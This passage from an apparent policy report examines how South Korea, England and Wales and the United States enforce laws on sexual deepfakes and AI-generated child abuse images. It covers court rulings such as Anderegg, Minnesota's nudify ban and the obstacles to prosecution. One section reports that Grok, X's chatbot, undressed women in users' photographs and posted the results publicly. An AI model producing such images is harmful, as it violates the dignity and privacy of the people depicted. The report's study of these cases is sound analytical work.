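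The police totals don't show what happened in court. The best-known trial concerned deepfakes of Seoul National University graduates that circulated on Telegram. In October 2024 a court sentenced the main defendant to ten years in prison, which an appeal court later reduced to nine. That case is atypical, because the typical suspect is a teenager. Korean courts can deal with people under 19 through the juvenile system, which can order counselling, probation or time in a juvenile institution without a criminal conviction. Even if the authorities proved every case, the number of convictions would be far below 1,438.

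### Comparing the three countries

The South Korean and American figures describe very different things. South Korea's 1,438 suspects outnumber the three American defendants by nearly 500 to one, although the United States has more than six times as many people.

| | United States | England and Wales | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 people charged | 1,047 offences leading to a charge or summons | 1,438 people apprehended |
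| Period | May 2025 to December 2026 | July 2021 to February 2026 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
| Authorities | Federal prosecutors | 25 of 43 police forces | All police |
| Images | Deepfakes of adults | Real and fake together | Deepfakes of adults and minors |
| Conduct | Publishing or threatening to publish | Sharing or threatening to share | Making, sharing, possessing or watching |

English-language newspapers usually call the Korean suspects "arrested", but police detained few of them, and detention is closer to what an American reader would understand by an arrest. Police apprehended 3,557 people in the whole operation and detained 221, or about 6%. If the same share applied to the deepfake suspects, police detained about 90 of the 1,438.

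The American figure is too small for a different reason. State and local police handle most crime in the United States, and the number of arrests like the one in Florida is unknown. If police in each state arrested only two people a year over sexual deepfakes, the national total would be 100 a year, not counting federal defendants.

Differences in the law also matter. In South Korea, a teenager who watches a sexual deepfake of a classmate on Telegram can become a suspect. In the United States, the Take It Down Act does not prohibit watching a sexual deepfake of an adult, or making one and keeping it private.

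A fair comparison would count the people charged over deepfakes of adults in the same 12 months, by every police force and prosecutor in each country, for conduct that is a crime in all three. None of the three publishes that number. South Korea comes closest because its police already separate deepfakes from real images. Its figures would also need to separate adult victims from minors, and suspects who shared images from those who only watched them, and to include prosecutors' decisions. In England and Wales, records of sharing offences would need to show whether AI was involved. The United States would need data from 50 states.

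### After the Grok images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, many users of X asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results in public replies. Regulators reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under its law on online platforms. California's attorney general opened an inquiry and sent Grok's developer, xAI, a letter demanding that it stop producing such images. In February, French police searched X's Paris offices as part of a wider criminal investigation.

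Of these, the two national blocks are clearly enforcement actions. An investigation becomes an enforcement action when the regulator issues an order or a fine, so a dataset should record the date each investigation opened and leave the outcome blank until there is a decision. In January the British government also promised to bring the offence of creating a fake intimate image into force, and the offence took effect on 6 February.

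A person in England who asks Grok for a fake nude of an adult now commits an offence by asking. It is harder to say who broke the law under the US Take It Down Act, because the crime is publishing and the chatbot's account posted the picture. The user could argue that he published nothing, although he asked for the image knowing that the reply would be public. To convict xAI or X, prosecutors would have to show that the company knowingly published it. According to the Congressional Research Service, that usually requires actual awareness of what the material is, though courts have sometimes accepted evidence of wilful blindness. A company that had received thousands of complaints would therefore be more exposed to prosecution.

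Many of the Grok images were also outside the American definition, which requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini doesn't qualify, however humiliating it is. Whether American law covers the remaining images is arguable. English law is wider and includes images of people in their underwear.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in 2024, before any federal law on sexual deepfakes existed. Beck reports that Chiu wrote to Apple and Google on 16 July 2026, demanding that they remove 13 nudify apps from their app stores. The same month, X sued a Grok user for misusing the chatbot, after police had arrested him over the exploitation of minors.

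### Minnesota's ban on nudify tools

Minnesota's new law, HF 1606, prohibits nudification technology and covers images of adults as well as minors. In July 2026 xAI asked a federal court to block it as a violation of the First Amendment. The case tests whether an American state can ban the tools used to make these images.

Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both nudify apps and Grok's pictures but thinks xAI is right about the law. He starts from a 2020 decision in which Minnesota's supreme court upheld the state's ban on sharing private sexual images. The court refused to treat such images as a new category of unprotected speech and applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

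The older law passed because it was narrow. It applied only to people who intentionally shared an image without consent when they knew, or should have known, that the person shown expected privacy. It also had seven exemptions, including for medical treatment, journalism and education. Masnick considers the new ban "ridiculously overbroad" by comparison, and says a law limited to AI-generated images of child sexual abuse might have survived.

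There is a reasonable case for regulating the tool anyway. The person who makes a fake nude can share it faster than any platform can remove it, and the victim may never find out who made it. The tool's developer is much easier to identify. But an adult may consent to having a picture altered, and a company that sells a general image generator can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed. Companies that sell voice cloning have the same problem.

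Until a court rules, the law's coverage of nudify tools is arguable. If the court blocks it, the grade becomes "barred".

The British offence is narrower because it depends on what the tool is for. An American law written that way might have a better chance in court. It would probably cover the 12 nudify companies that the FTC warned, but not a general chatbot like Grok.

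## Cases over AI-generated images of child sexual abuse

The law is much stronger when the person in a fake sexual image is a child. American companies must report the abuse images they find, specialist police units investigate these cases, and possession alone is usually a crime. If existing law works well against any AI harm, it ought to work here. But in August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution protects one kind of possession.

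### Real children and invented children

American federal prosecutors choose between two sets of statutes, mainly according to whether the child exists.

The child pornography statutes (many courts now write "child sexual abuse material") cover images of real children, including innocent photographs that somebody has made sexual, even if nobody abused the child. Several appeals courts have upheld convictions over altered photographs because the images harm an identifiable child. The Supreme Court has never decided whether such convictions can stand.

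When the child doesn't exist, prosecutors mostly use obscenity law. Section 1466A of title 18 covers visual depictions of any kind, including computer-generated ones, but prosecutors have to prove that the image is obscene. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), an image is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, as judged by the average person applying community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Prosecutors don't have to prove obscenity when the image shows a real child.

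The penalties are largely the same under both sets of statutes. Distributing or receiving the images carries five to 20 years in prison, and possessing them generally carries up to 10.

Pfefferkorn, in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, expects platforms to report computer-generated and real abuse images without separating them, and to leave prosecutors and courts to work out which is which. Some of the reports about AI will therefore concern images that are hard or impossible to prosecute.

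### From *Free Speech Coalition* to *Anderegg*

The constitutional question goes back to *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone for possessing obscene material at home. In 1982 the Court held that states could ban the sale of sexual images of children, obscene or not, because making them involves abusing a child and each copy adds to the harm. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it allowed states to punish possession of such images even at home, because doing so might shrink the market for them.

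In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban on child sexual abuse images to computer-generated images that appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because its earlier rulings rested on harm to the children in the pictures, and these pictures showed no real children. Nobody had challenged a separate provision on altered photographs of real children, and the Court left it in place.

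Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which created section 1466A. That section's ban on images of invented children mainly covers obscene ones. According to the Justice Department's Supreme Court petition in *United States v. Williams*, Congress also replaced a provision on material advertised as child pornography. The Supreme Court upheld the replacement in 2008, so a seller who passes off AI images as photographs of real abuse can be guilty based on the offer alone.

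The prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, tested section 1466A. Prosecutors accused him of using an AI image generator to make obscene images of children and sending some to a minor. They conceded that the images showed no actual child. A trial judge dismissed the possession charge but kept the others, and the government appealed.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States v. Anderegg*, wrote that the court had "some concerns" about the line set by the older cases but was not free to change it. The government had argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines, and because *Stanley* concerned only obscene images of adults. The judges answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed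 state lines too, and that the 1969 decision depended on the privacy of the home, regardless of what the films showed.

The government then argued that even images of invented children endanger real ones. It gave four reasons:

- Abusers can use the images to groom children.
- The images may make abuse seem normal.
- Banning them would help shrink the market for images of real abuse.
- Realistic fakes make it harder to prove that the child in any picture is real.

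The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002 but left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between such images and abuse. The appeals court found that prosecutors had only repeated those arguments. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

In a concurring opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), Lee and a second judge asked the Supreme Court for guidance and raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers have found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If AI models learn from such images, demand for generated images might add to demand for real ones, which was the concern in *Osborne*. This seems the most promising argument for a future prosecution, because in 2002 the Court was considering images made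 without any real child. But prosecutors would need evidence about how a particular model was trained, and developers rarely publish it.

### What the ruling leaves in place

The ruling removed one of the four charges. Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor under 16.

On the four-grade scale, federal coverage of obscene images now looks like this:

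| Conduct | Altered photograph of a real child | Invented child |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Clear | Clear |
| Making and keeping at home | Clear | Arguable |
| Only possessing at home | Clear | Barred in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin; arguable elsewhere |

The government's appeal concerned only possession, so the law on making an image in private is still arguable. The trial judge let the production charge stand, but a defendant who never shared anything could argue that *Stanley* should protect production too.

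Other courts may disagree with the Seventh Circuit. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from Arkansas to North Dakota, upheld Eddie Seaton's conviction over obscene anime images. The court reasoned that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional (Hall Approved's copy of the decision, *United States v. Eddie Seaton*). In 2019 the same court had rejected a challenge to the possession offence as a whole. Neither case directly contradicts *Anderegg*, which decided only whether the government could apply the possession offence to images kept at home. Seaton asked the Supreme Court to take his case in March 2026, but there is no sign that it agreed.

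The government normally has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to review an appeals court's decision. In Anderegg's case, that period ended on 23 November 2026, unless a justice extended it by up to 60 days or a request for rehearing delayed it. No petition, extension or request for rehearing appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether further review is pending. On 10 November, Calvert (2026) was still urging the Court to clarify the law, in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

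### American prosecutions

Public announcements and news reports up to early December 2026 identify at least ten federal defendants accused of making or possessing AI-generated or AI-altered images of children. Courts have sentenced six of them and a jury has convicted a seventh. Anderegg and two people charged in September 2026 were still awaiting trial, as far as is publicly known.

The earliest of the ten is a child psychiatrist in North Carolina who was sentenced to 40 years in prison in November 2023. He had used AI to alter photographs of real girls, but he had also secretly filmed children, which explains much of the sentence. James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, is also among the ten because he admitted one count of producing obscene images of children.

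The Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced To Federal Prison* describes the closest match to the charge that Anderegg defeated. The defendant received two years in prison for possessing an obscene depiction of a minor, which he had made with a phone app. He pleaded guilty in January 2025 in Florida, where the Seventh Circuit's ruling doesn't apply.

In most of the other cases, AI was only part of the conduct. In February 2026, an Ohio jury convicted a man on four counts covering both child pornography and obscene images, according to the Justice Department's *Repeat sex offender convicted at trial of child pornography crimes*. A North Carolina man was sentenced to 78 months for possessing abuse material, only some of it AI-generated (Justice Department, *Charlotte Man Sentenced To 6 ½ Years*). The Justice Department's *Alaska Man Who Received Images of Child Pornography* mentions AI-generated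 images in its headline, but the man pleaded guilty to receiving child pornography from another offender, which is another example of charge substitution.

A researcher who removed duplicates by headline might merge two separate cases reported in September 2026. The Justice Department's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026) concerns a man from Washington County, Utah. Thirteen days later, Tech Times UK's *Washington Man Allegedly Used AI to Turn Hundreds of Children's Public Photos* (2026) reported a new charge against a different man. The same month, the FBI announced charges against an Oregon postmaster accused of altering innocuous photographs of children, according to Newsroom America.

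Company reports probably led to several of these cases, but the announcements seldom explain how an investigation began. According to the court record, the Anderegg investigation began when Meta reported an Instagram user to the CyberTipline in October 2023. Police then linked the account to him.

State cases are harder to count. About 45 states had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited abuse images by late 2025, according to the campaign group Enough Abuse, but no agency publishes a national total of arrests. One arrest near Chicago involved more than 50,000 images, according to CBS News' *More than 50,000 AI-generated child sexual abuse images found at Antioch home*, but a dataset that counts people would record it as one case. In December 2024 Pennsylvania prosecutors charged two teenage boys over fake nudes of about 60 girls, most of them pupils at their school. Cases like that often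 go to juvenile courts, which keep most of their records confidential.

Searching for state obscenity charges would not solve the problem, because prosecutors increasingly bring them against people who share intimate images of adults without consent (*The Myth Revisited*, a 2026 law journal article).

The ten federal defendants found over about three years are a minimum, and probably a small part of the total. Federal courts sentence roughly 1,400 people a year for child pornography offences. If AI images featured in only 2% of those cases, there would be 28 defendants a year. A search of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's case files would give a better count.

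### Offences in England and Wales

Images of children who do not exist are much easier to prosecute under English law. Since 1994 the ban on indecent photographs of children has also covered "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs, however they were made. Making or sharing one carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing one up to five. A separate offence covers drawings and cartoons. Possessing the images Anderegg allegedly kept at home would have been a crime in England.

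In the best-known British case, a judge in Bolton jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years in October 2024. Nelson had used software with AI features to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, often for paying customers. He also admitted encouraging others to rape children, so his sentence isn't a guide to the usual sentence for making the images alone.

Before 2026 the images were illegal, but software built to produce them was not. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it an offence to make, possess or supply such software, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. No prosecution under the new offence appears to have become public, but the Act became law only in April, so this is not evidence of neglect. Police who find the software on a suspect's computer will usually find images too, and prosecutors may bring only the older, more serious charge over the images. The new offence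 may therefore lead to few convictions even if police often use it to justify searches or arrests.

### European operations and the seized websites

The largest known police operation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse is Operation Cumberland, which Danish police led with support from Europol, the European Union's police agency. In November 2024 they arrested a Danish man who allegedly ran a website where people paid to see such images. In February 2025 Europol announced that police in 19 countries had identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 and searched 33 homes. Those arrests covered 9% of the suspects, but they were only the first wave. Europol said the investigation was harder because many countries lacked laws on wholly artificial images. In those countries, a suspect might go uncharged because of a gap in the law rather than weak enforcement.

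In October 2026 the FBI seized two websites that sold abuse images, and French police arrested a 25-year-old man suspected of running them. Although the suspect lived in France, the FBI could seize the sites because the company that manages their addresses is in Virginia. Investigators had learned of the sites in 2024, so closing them took about two years.

*FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the sites carried AI-generated deepfakes, but most of the material it describes came from girls' hacked or recorded social media accounts. A dataset should count the operation as two seizures and one arrest in which AI was incidental. The Justice Department's announcement left out the police affidavit's statement that the sites carried content that violates the Take It Down Act.

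### Is the enforcement rate higher here?

Harm estimates from NCMEC's hotline for 2025 range from 7,000 to 182,000 reports worldwide, depending on the definition, and could serve as the denominator for an enforcement rate. About 9% of hotline reports concern users in the United States.

For the numerator, the nearest figure covers online child exploitation of every kind. The Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, a federally funded network of specialist police units, made about 12,600 arrests in fiscal year 2024. Roughly 1.9 million hotline reports a year concern users in the United States, which gives about seven arrests per 1,000 reports. If reports about AI led to arrests at the same rate, these would be the results:

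| 2025 reports that count as AI cases | Worldwide | United States, estimated | Expected arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users possessing, making or trying to make images, broad definition | 182,000 | 16,000 | 110 |
| The same, without uploads that had no text prompt | 37,000 | 3,300 | 23 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated images | 7,000 | 630 | 4 |

The ten known federal defendants, spread over several years, could mean poor enforcement if the table's top row is closer to the truth, or good enforcement if the bottom row is. The table can't be used to tell which without a full count of arrests.

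Seven arrests per 1,000 reports is also close to the rough rate for online crime in general, between three and ten per 1,000, even though this field has specialist police and strict laws. The comparison is probably unfair, because fraud victims write their own complaints, while software sends most reports of child abuse images, including many about the same person or picture. When companies search more thoroughly, the number of arrests per report can fall even if police arrest more people. But some of the 12,600 arrests came from undercover work rather than hotline reports, which makes the rate look too high.

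British figures don't resolve it either. The National Crime Agency said in 2025 that police were arresting around 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse, while 25 police forces brought 1,047 charges over intimate images in four and a half years. This suggests that police put much more effort into child abuse cases, but the comparison sets arrests against charges, and the agency's figure doesn't separate AI cases.

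An American or British offender who makes fake sexual images of a child quite likely faces a greater risk of prosecution than one who makes them of an adult, but the published data cannot prove this. A useful test would need the number of distinct suspects whom NCMEC refers to American police over AI images, and the number of those whom prosecutors charge.

### When the government orders a search

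American law doesn't require companies to search for abuse images. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, argued in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) that requiring these searches could help offenders go free.

She was criticizing a settlement that the FTC and the state of Utah reached in September 2025 with Aylo, the company behind Pornhub. The FTC and Utah had accused Aylo of hosting thousands of child abuse images and non-consensual videos while claiming to forbid them. Aylo agreed to pay Utah $5 million, with another $10 million due if it breaks the terms. The order also requires Aylo to check all content before publication, including by comparing it with known abuse images. Meador (2025), one of the FTC's commissioners, defended the settlement partly by warning that AI deepfakes would make such abuses far worse.

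The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to search somebody's files. It doesn't restrict a private company that searches on its own initiative. But if the government forces a company to search, the company becomes the government's agent and needs a warrant, which no company can obtain. A court may then exclude whatever the search found, including the images. Pfefferkorn also worried that defendants caught by other platforms would argue that those companies now scan out of fear of the FTC.

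American courts treat searches differently when nobody has ordered them, and prosecutors have won two cases on that ground. In 2025 the Second Circuit ruled against a man whom police had traced through a report from the messaging app Kik, because Kik had scanned his account voluntarily, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken by ECSPs to Rout Out*. (An ECSP is an electronic communication service provider.) Another defendant's similar challenge to Google's scans of his photographs also failed, Courthouse News reported.

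Some readers replied that the Aylo order already addresses this problem. People who upload files must tick a box agreeing to the review and giving up any privacy rights in the files. Prosecutors could therefore argue that users consented, or that nobody expects privacy for a video submitted to a public website. In Techdirt's *The World’s Most Popular Porn Site Is a Government Agent Now*, Pfefferkorn accepted that this might work and that her prediction of defendants walking free might be wrong, but she thought there were good arguments against it. Her colleague Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment specialist, doubts that a user's contract with a company can remove the user's rights against the government. She added that even failed motions would take up prosecutors' time in every case.

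The reply is convincing for Aylo because its users upload videos for strangers to watch. It would be much weaker for private messages, cloud storage or an AI image generator, where people expect their uploads to stay private. AI companies supply a growing share of reports, so a law that forced them to scan their users' files could increase the number of reports and make each one harder to use in court.

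## Finding out why a law yields few cases

A law can yield few cases for many reasons, and they need different remedies. Extra detectives won't help if victims never contact the police, and a new offence won't help if prosecutors already have a suitable one but can't prove it. Each cause should make cases drop out at a particular step between the harm and the conviction. A researcher can test for a cause by checking whether cases do drop out at that step and comparing the loss with that for similar crimes committed without AI.

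### Gaps in the law

If no law covers the conduct, there should be no cases, however many victims complain, and cases should start to appear once a legislature changes the law to cover it. Grading a law's coverage before counting cases will find most of these gaps. Immunities are easier to overlook, because a law may cover the harm while another statute protects the company.

The main American example is Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. In 1997, in *Zeran v. America Online*, a federal appeals court applied the immunity even to a service that knew the material was unlawful. According to *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (Louk, 2026), platforms have used the immunity to get victims' lawsuits dismissed early. Louk is a deputy city attorney in San Francisco, whose office sued the operators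 of 16 nudify sites.

Section 230's immunity doesn't protect the person who made or posted a fake, or a company that helped to create it, and it doesn't restrict federal criminal prosecutions. Louk thinks nudify sites clearly help to create the images. Section 230 could therefore explain a shortage of civil suits and state cases against platforms that only host the images, but not why police charge so few users.

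The FTC enforces the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal duty through civil action, so Section 230's exception for federal crimes doesn't obviously apply. Louk writes that perhaps most commentators think platforms can't use Section 230 immunity against the FTC, because the Act is part of section 223 of the Communications Act, which Section 230 expressly exempts. That argument fits the Act's crimes better than the removal duty, since only the criminal part of the Act amended section 223. Still, Congress plainly meant the duty to bind platforms, and a court would probably hesitate to read it as unenforceable. On a narrower view, the immunity gives way only to the FTC, and a platform could still use it against a victim who sues over an ignored removal request.

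No court has had to choose between these views, because the FTC hasn't publicly sued a platform over the duty. Section 230 therefore can't have defeated a lawsuit, though it may have discouraged one. In Minnesota, a federal judge threw out X's claim that the immunity overrides the state's election deepfake law, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The judge did so because X hadn't shown the law could harm it in a way that gave it the right to sue, as Weld (2025) reports in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on how far the immunity extends. Women are suing xAI over pictures that Grok made of them, and their case may be a better test. A California judge has refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

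### Unreported and unrecorded cases

If cases are few mainly because victims don't go to the police, surveys should find many victims and police should receive few reports, but the charge rate among recorded offences should be about normal. Researchers can check this by asking survey respondents whether they told the police and, if not, why. Only 4% of British helpline users went to the police, which fits the hypothesis. But recorded intimate-image offences also have a low charge rate, so underreporting can't be the whole explanation.

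Some victims report a crime and never appear in the statistics. Jones writes that when some women reported that their abusers had threatened to share intimate images, officers told them police could act only after the images had appeared. Making such a threat has been a crime in England and Wales since June 2021. If those officers recorded no offence, the cases are missing from Refuge's 21,905, and a smaller share of reports leads to a charge than the published charge rate implies. To find out how often this happens, an auditor would have to read a sample of calls and check whether police recorded a crime each time a caller described one.

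If AI use goes unrecorded, by contrast, the total number of offences and charges would be right, but the number labelled as involving AI would be far too low. Researchers can estimate how many AI cases were left unlabelled by reading a sample of the unlabelled cases, as Rafe and Das did with the Texas crash reports.

### Suspects who are anonymous or abroad

If anonymity is the reason a law yields few cases, police files should contain many cases with no named suspect. Louk describes why that might happen with deepfakes. Users create disposable accounts and conceal their location with virtual private networks, and other people quickly repost the images. Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift were viewed more than 45 million times in 17 hours. The owners of nudify sites often register their web addresses with false or outdated details, and many operate from abroad.

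Refuge's figures don't fit this explanation well. Police identified a suspect in at least 61% of the intimate-image offences, and charged nobody in about 92% of the cases with an identified suspect. (*Closing the intimate image abuse gap* (2026), in the trade magazine *Police Professional*, gives the second figure as 56%, but that is the share of all recorded offences.) So in most of the cases, police identified a suspect but charged nobody.

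The English figures may not apply to deepfakes, because those figures include many real pictures shared by former partners, whom victims can name. According to testimony cited in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), more than half of victims don't know who targeted them. Victims who do know are probably more likely to go to the police, so both figures could be right.

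South Korea has the best data on how foreign companies respond to police. Police there sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 responses, or 58%, according to The Korea Times. The article doesn't give the period or the number of requests that concerned deepfakes, and some of the responses may have been refusals.

Even so, Korean police solved 80% of the deepfake cases reported in their 2024–25 operation. They probably identified many suspects without the platforms' help. More than 90% of deepfake suspects were in their teens or twenties, and when a teenager shares a fake of a classmate, local police can question witnesses and examine phones. Unanswered requests may matter more when the offender has no personal connection to the victim. Korean police could test this by comparing the share of cases they solved when a platform answered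 with the share they solved when it didn't.

Getting images removed is harder. Kim Byung-joon of the Korea Communications Standards Commission, which polices online content, said that foreign sites rarely comply with its requests. The commission then asks Korean internet providers to block the material, which remains online elsewhere. Cho Seung-no, the Seoul cybercrime investigator, wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, the treaty that American and French authorities used in the CFAKE website case. The Council of Europe invited the country to join in 2023. A newer United Nations treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect and had three by mid-2026, according to TechTarget.

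For fraud, a bigger obstacle is probably that offenders are abroad. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia or China. American prosecutors indicted the alleged head of the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, but he is believed to still be in Russia. The FTC describes international enforcement as "both difficult and expensive", so it has pursued companies with an American presence that handle the money. One of them, Paddle, agreed to pay $5 million over its work for tech-support telemarketers.

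### Evidence and withdrawal

In the English data, most cases with an identified suspect end because the victim withdraws or the evidence is too weak. Jones gives several reasons for the weak evidence. Victims often don't have the image, and police can be slow to get it from the suspect's phone or computer. Officers sometimes give suspects time to delete everything by inviting them to a voluntary interview. In some cases they took the victim's phone instead of the suspect's. These accounts come from Refuge's own clients, who may have had worse experiences than most, and Jones doesn't say how common each failure is. The police category for weak evidence also includes cases where officers have named a suspect but cannot find them, so not all of it reflects poor work with digital evidence.

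Prosecutors can lack usable evidence even when the suspect is known, as in an American case described by Louk. In October 2023 a New Jersey teenager found out that a classmate had made nude deepfakes of her with the website Clothoff and shared them on Snapchat. Prosecutors brought no charges because investigators couldn't use what school officials had collected, and the boy and the witnesses refused to cooperate or hand over their devices. She sued the boy in 2024 and the site's alleged operator, a company in the British Virgin Islands, in 2025. Her complaint alleges that people in Belarus run it.

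Withdrawal is harder to interpret. *Police Professional* points out that the offence is often part of a pattern of control by a partner or former partner, so a woman may withdraw under pressure from the man she reported. Others withdraw because officers blamed them for taking the picture, or because they don't want a series of strangers to look at it. Some may decide that a prosecution isn't worth the trouble once the image is gone.

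The timing of withdrawals would help separate these causes. Many withdrawals in the first few days would suggest that the first conversation with police went badly, while steady withdrawals over many months would suggest that delay was wearing victims down. A stronger test would be to introduce specialist support workers in some police districts before others. If withdrawals fell only in the districts with support workers, that would indicate that lack of support was a major cause.

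### Staff, skills and money

The best-known British assessment is *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), which Joe Burton, Ardi Janjeva and two colleagues wrote for the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It concludes that British law enforcement is "not adequately equipped to prevent, disrupt or investigate AI-enabled crime", as quoted by The Stack. It proposes an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency, which would collect data from across law enforcement on how criminals use AI. The taskforce could also produce a national count of AI cases, which Britain lacks.

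The report is based on four months of research, including interviews with people in government, industry and law enforcement in Britain and Europe, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. Practitioners know which tools they lack, but they also have a reason to ask for more. Interviews also can't show how many cases a force lost because of a missing tool.

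In the United States the shortage is easier to measure. Gould (2026), the FTC's acting inspector general, or internal watchdog, reports in *FY 2025 Report on the FTC’s Top Management and Performance Challenges* that about 250 employees left the agency in fiscal year 2025, nearly double the usual number. They left after the agency offered them incentives to go. Three attorneys joined between the change of president in January 2025 and the end of that September. Congress then cut the agency's 2026 budget by about 10%, to $383.6 million, and required it to spend at least $10 million of that on the Take It Down Act.

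In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC requests 1,183 full-time positions, 583 of them for consumer protection. The agency has duties under more than 80 laws. It plans to devote 71 staff and $17.8 million to privacy and identity protection, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Chair Says He Wants to Reduce Agency Staffing Levels by 15%* (2025) reported that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wanted to shrink the agency to about 1,100 people.

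If the loss of staff were the main constraint, the FTC should have brought fewer cases of every kind since 2025, but its impersonation cases did not fall. The agency brought five in the rule's first year, and Gould counts 11 by February 2026, or six more in about 11 months. Two more suits from April 2026 bring the total to at least 13, though public lists of cases show only nine. Lawyers may have started some of the later cases before their colleagues left, so the departures could still reduce the number of cases.

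Staffing also can't explain why there are so few cases relative to complaints. The FTC received about 1.7 million reports of impostor scams between January 2024 and September 2025 and brought roughly one case for every 150,000 reports. With ten times as many cases, there would still be 15,000 reports for each one. The agency has to choose defendants with many victims, such as the American Tax Service companies, which allegedly took tens of millions of dollars a year.

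### Prosecutors' choices and hidden cases

Prosecutors may have usable evidence against many people but charge only the worst offenders. The three federal defendants known to have been charged under the Take It Down Act allegedly targeted nearly 150 women between them, which fits this explanation, but they may also have been the easiest offenders to find. Declined cases would be better evidence. American federal prosecutors record a reason when they decline a case, and a researcher could request those records for cases involving intimate images. If many of the declined cases had strong evidence and few victims, that would confirm that prosecutors are being selective. If police had referred hardly any cases, that would mean cases are being lost before they reach prosecutors.

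Other prosecutions don't appear in the count, usually because prosecutors charged the conduct under a different law. For example, xAI said in its lawsuit against Minnesota that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts over the use of Grok to create child-exploitation images and had sent 73,604 reports to NCMEC. At least 244 arrests followed, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

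Over three years, public announcements identified about ten federal defendants charged over AI-generated images of children, while one company's reports led to 24 times as many arrests in about seven months. Both counts could be right, since some of the arrests may have happened abroad and state and local police probably made many of them. But the gap between the counts suggests that searching press releases finds only a small part of the enforcement against this crime.

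The 244 arrests amount to about three per 1,000 reports. That is a minimum, because investigations take months and police don't always tell a company about an arrest. Several reports may also concern the same user. Since xAI can usually tell police which account made an image, anonymity is unlikely to explain all of the remaining gap between reports and arrests.

### Harm that is rare or prevented

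A law may also yield few cases because few people break it. In March 2025, Burton and colleagues thought criminal use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating, so low case counts from that period may partly reflect low levels of crime. That explanation gets weaker each year, and surveys and counts of websites already contradict it for sexual deepfakes.

A law's preventive effect is hard to see in case counts. Minnesota's ban on nudification technology took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and no case under it appears to have become public. But *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by early September xAI had disabled Grok's ability to nudify pictures for users in the state. A researcher who counted only cases would find none and miss the law's main effect.

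The change could matter more than many prosecutions. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days after X launched an image-editing feature. No police force could investigate offences at that speed. But people in Minnesota can still use other services or disguise their location, and someone in another state can still make a fake of a Minnesotan. A researcher could find out whether the harm fell by asking people in Minnesota and neighbouring Wisconsin the same survey questions before and after the ban.

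The law's future is uncertain. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to suspend it while xAI's lawsuit continues, partly because the company had waited almost three months to sue. He didn't decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and xAI appealed the same day.

Authorities also stop harm without a defendant. The FBI's Operation Level Up contacts people while fraudsters are still deceiving them, and the bureau says it has warned more than 8,000 people and prevented over $500 million in losses since January 2024. Most of the 16 nudify sites that San Francisco sued are no longer accessible, although only two had settled by the end of 2025. A site may reopen under another name, so an independent count of sites or victims is needed to confirm that the harm fell.

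### One law and 25 police forces

Police forces in England and Wales enforce the same intimate-image laws, yet their charge rates differ widely. The figures below, for July 2021 to February 2026, come from Jones.

| Police force | Offences recorded | Charged or summonsed | Charge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
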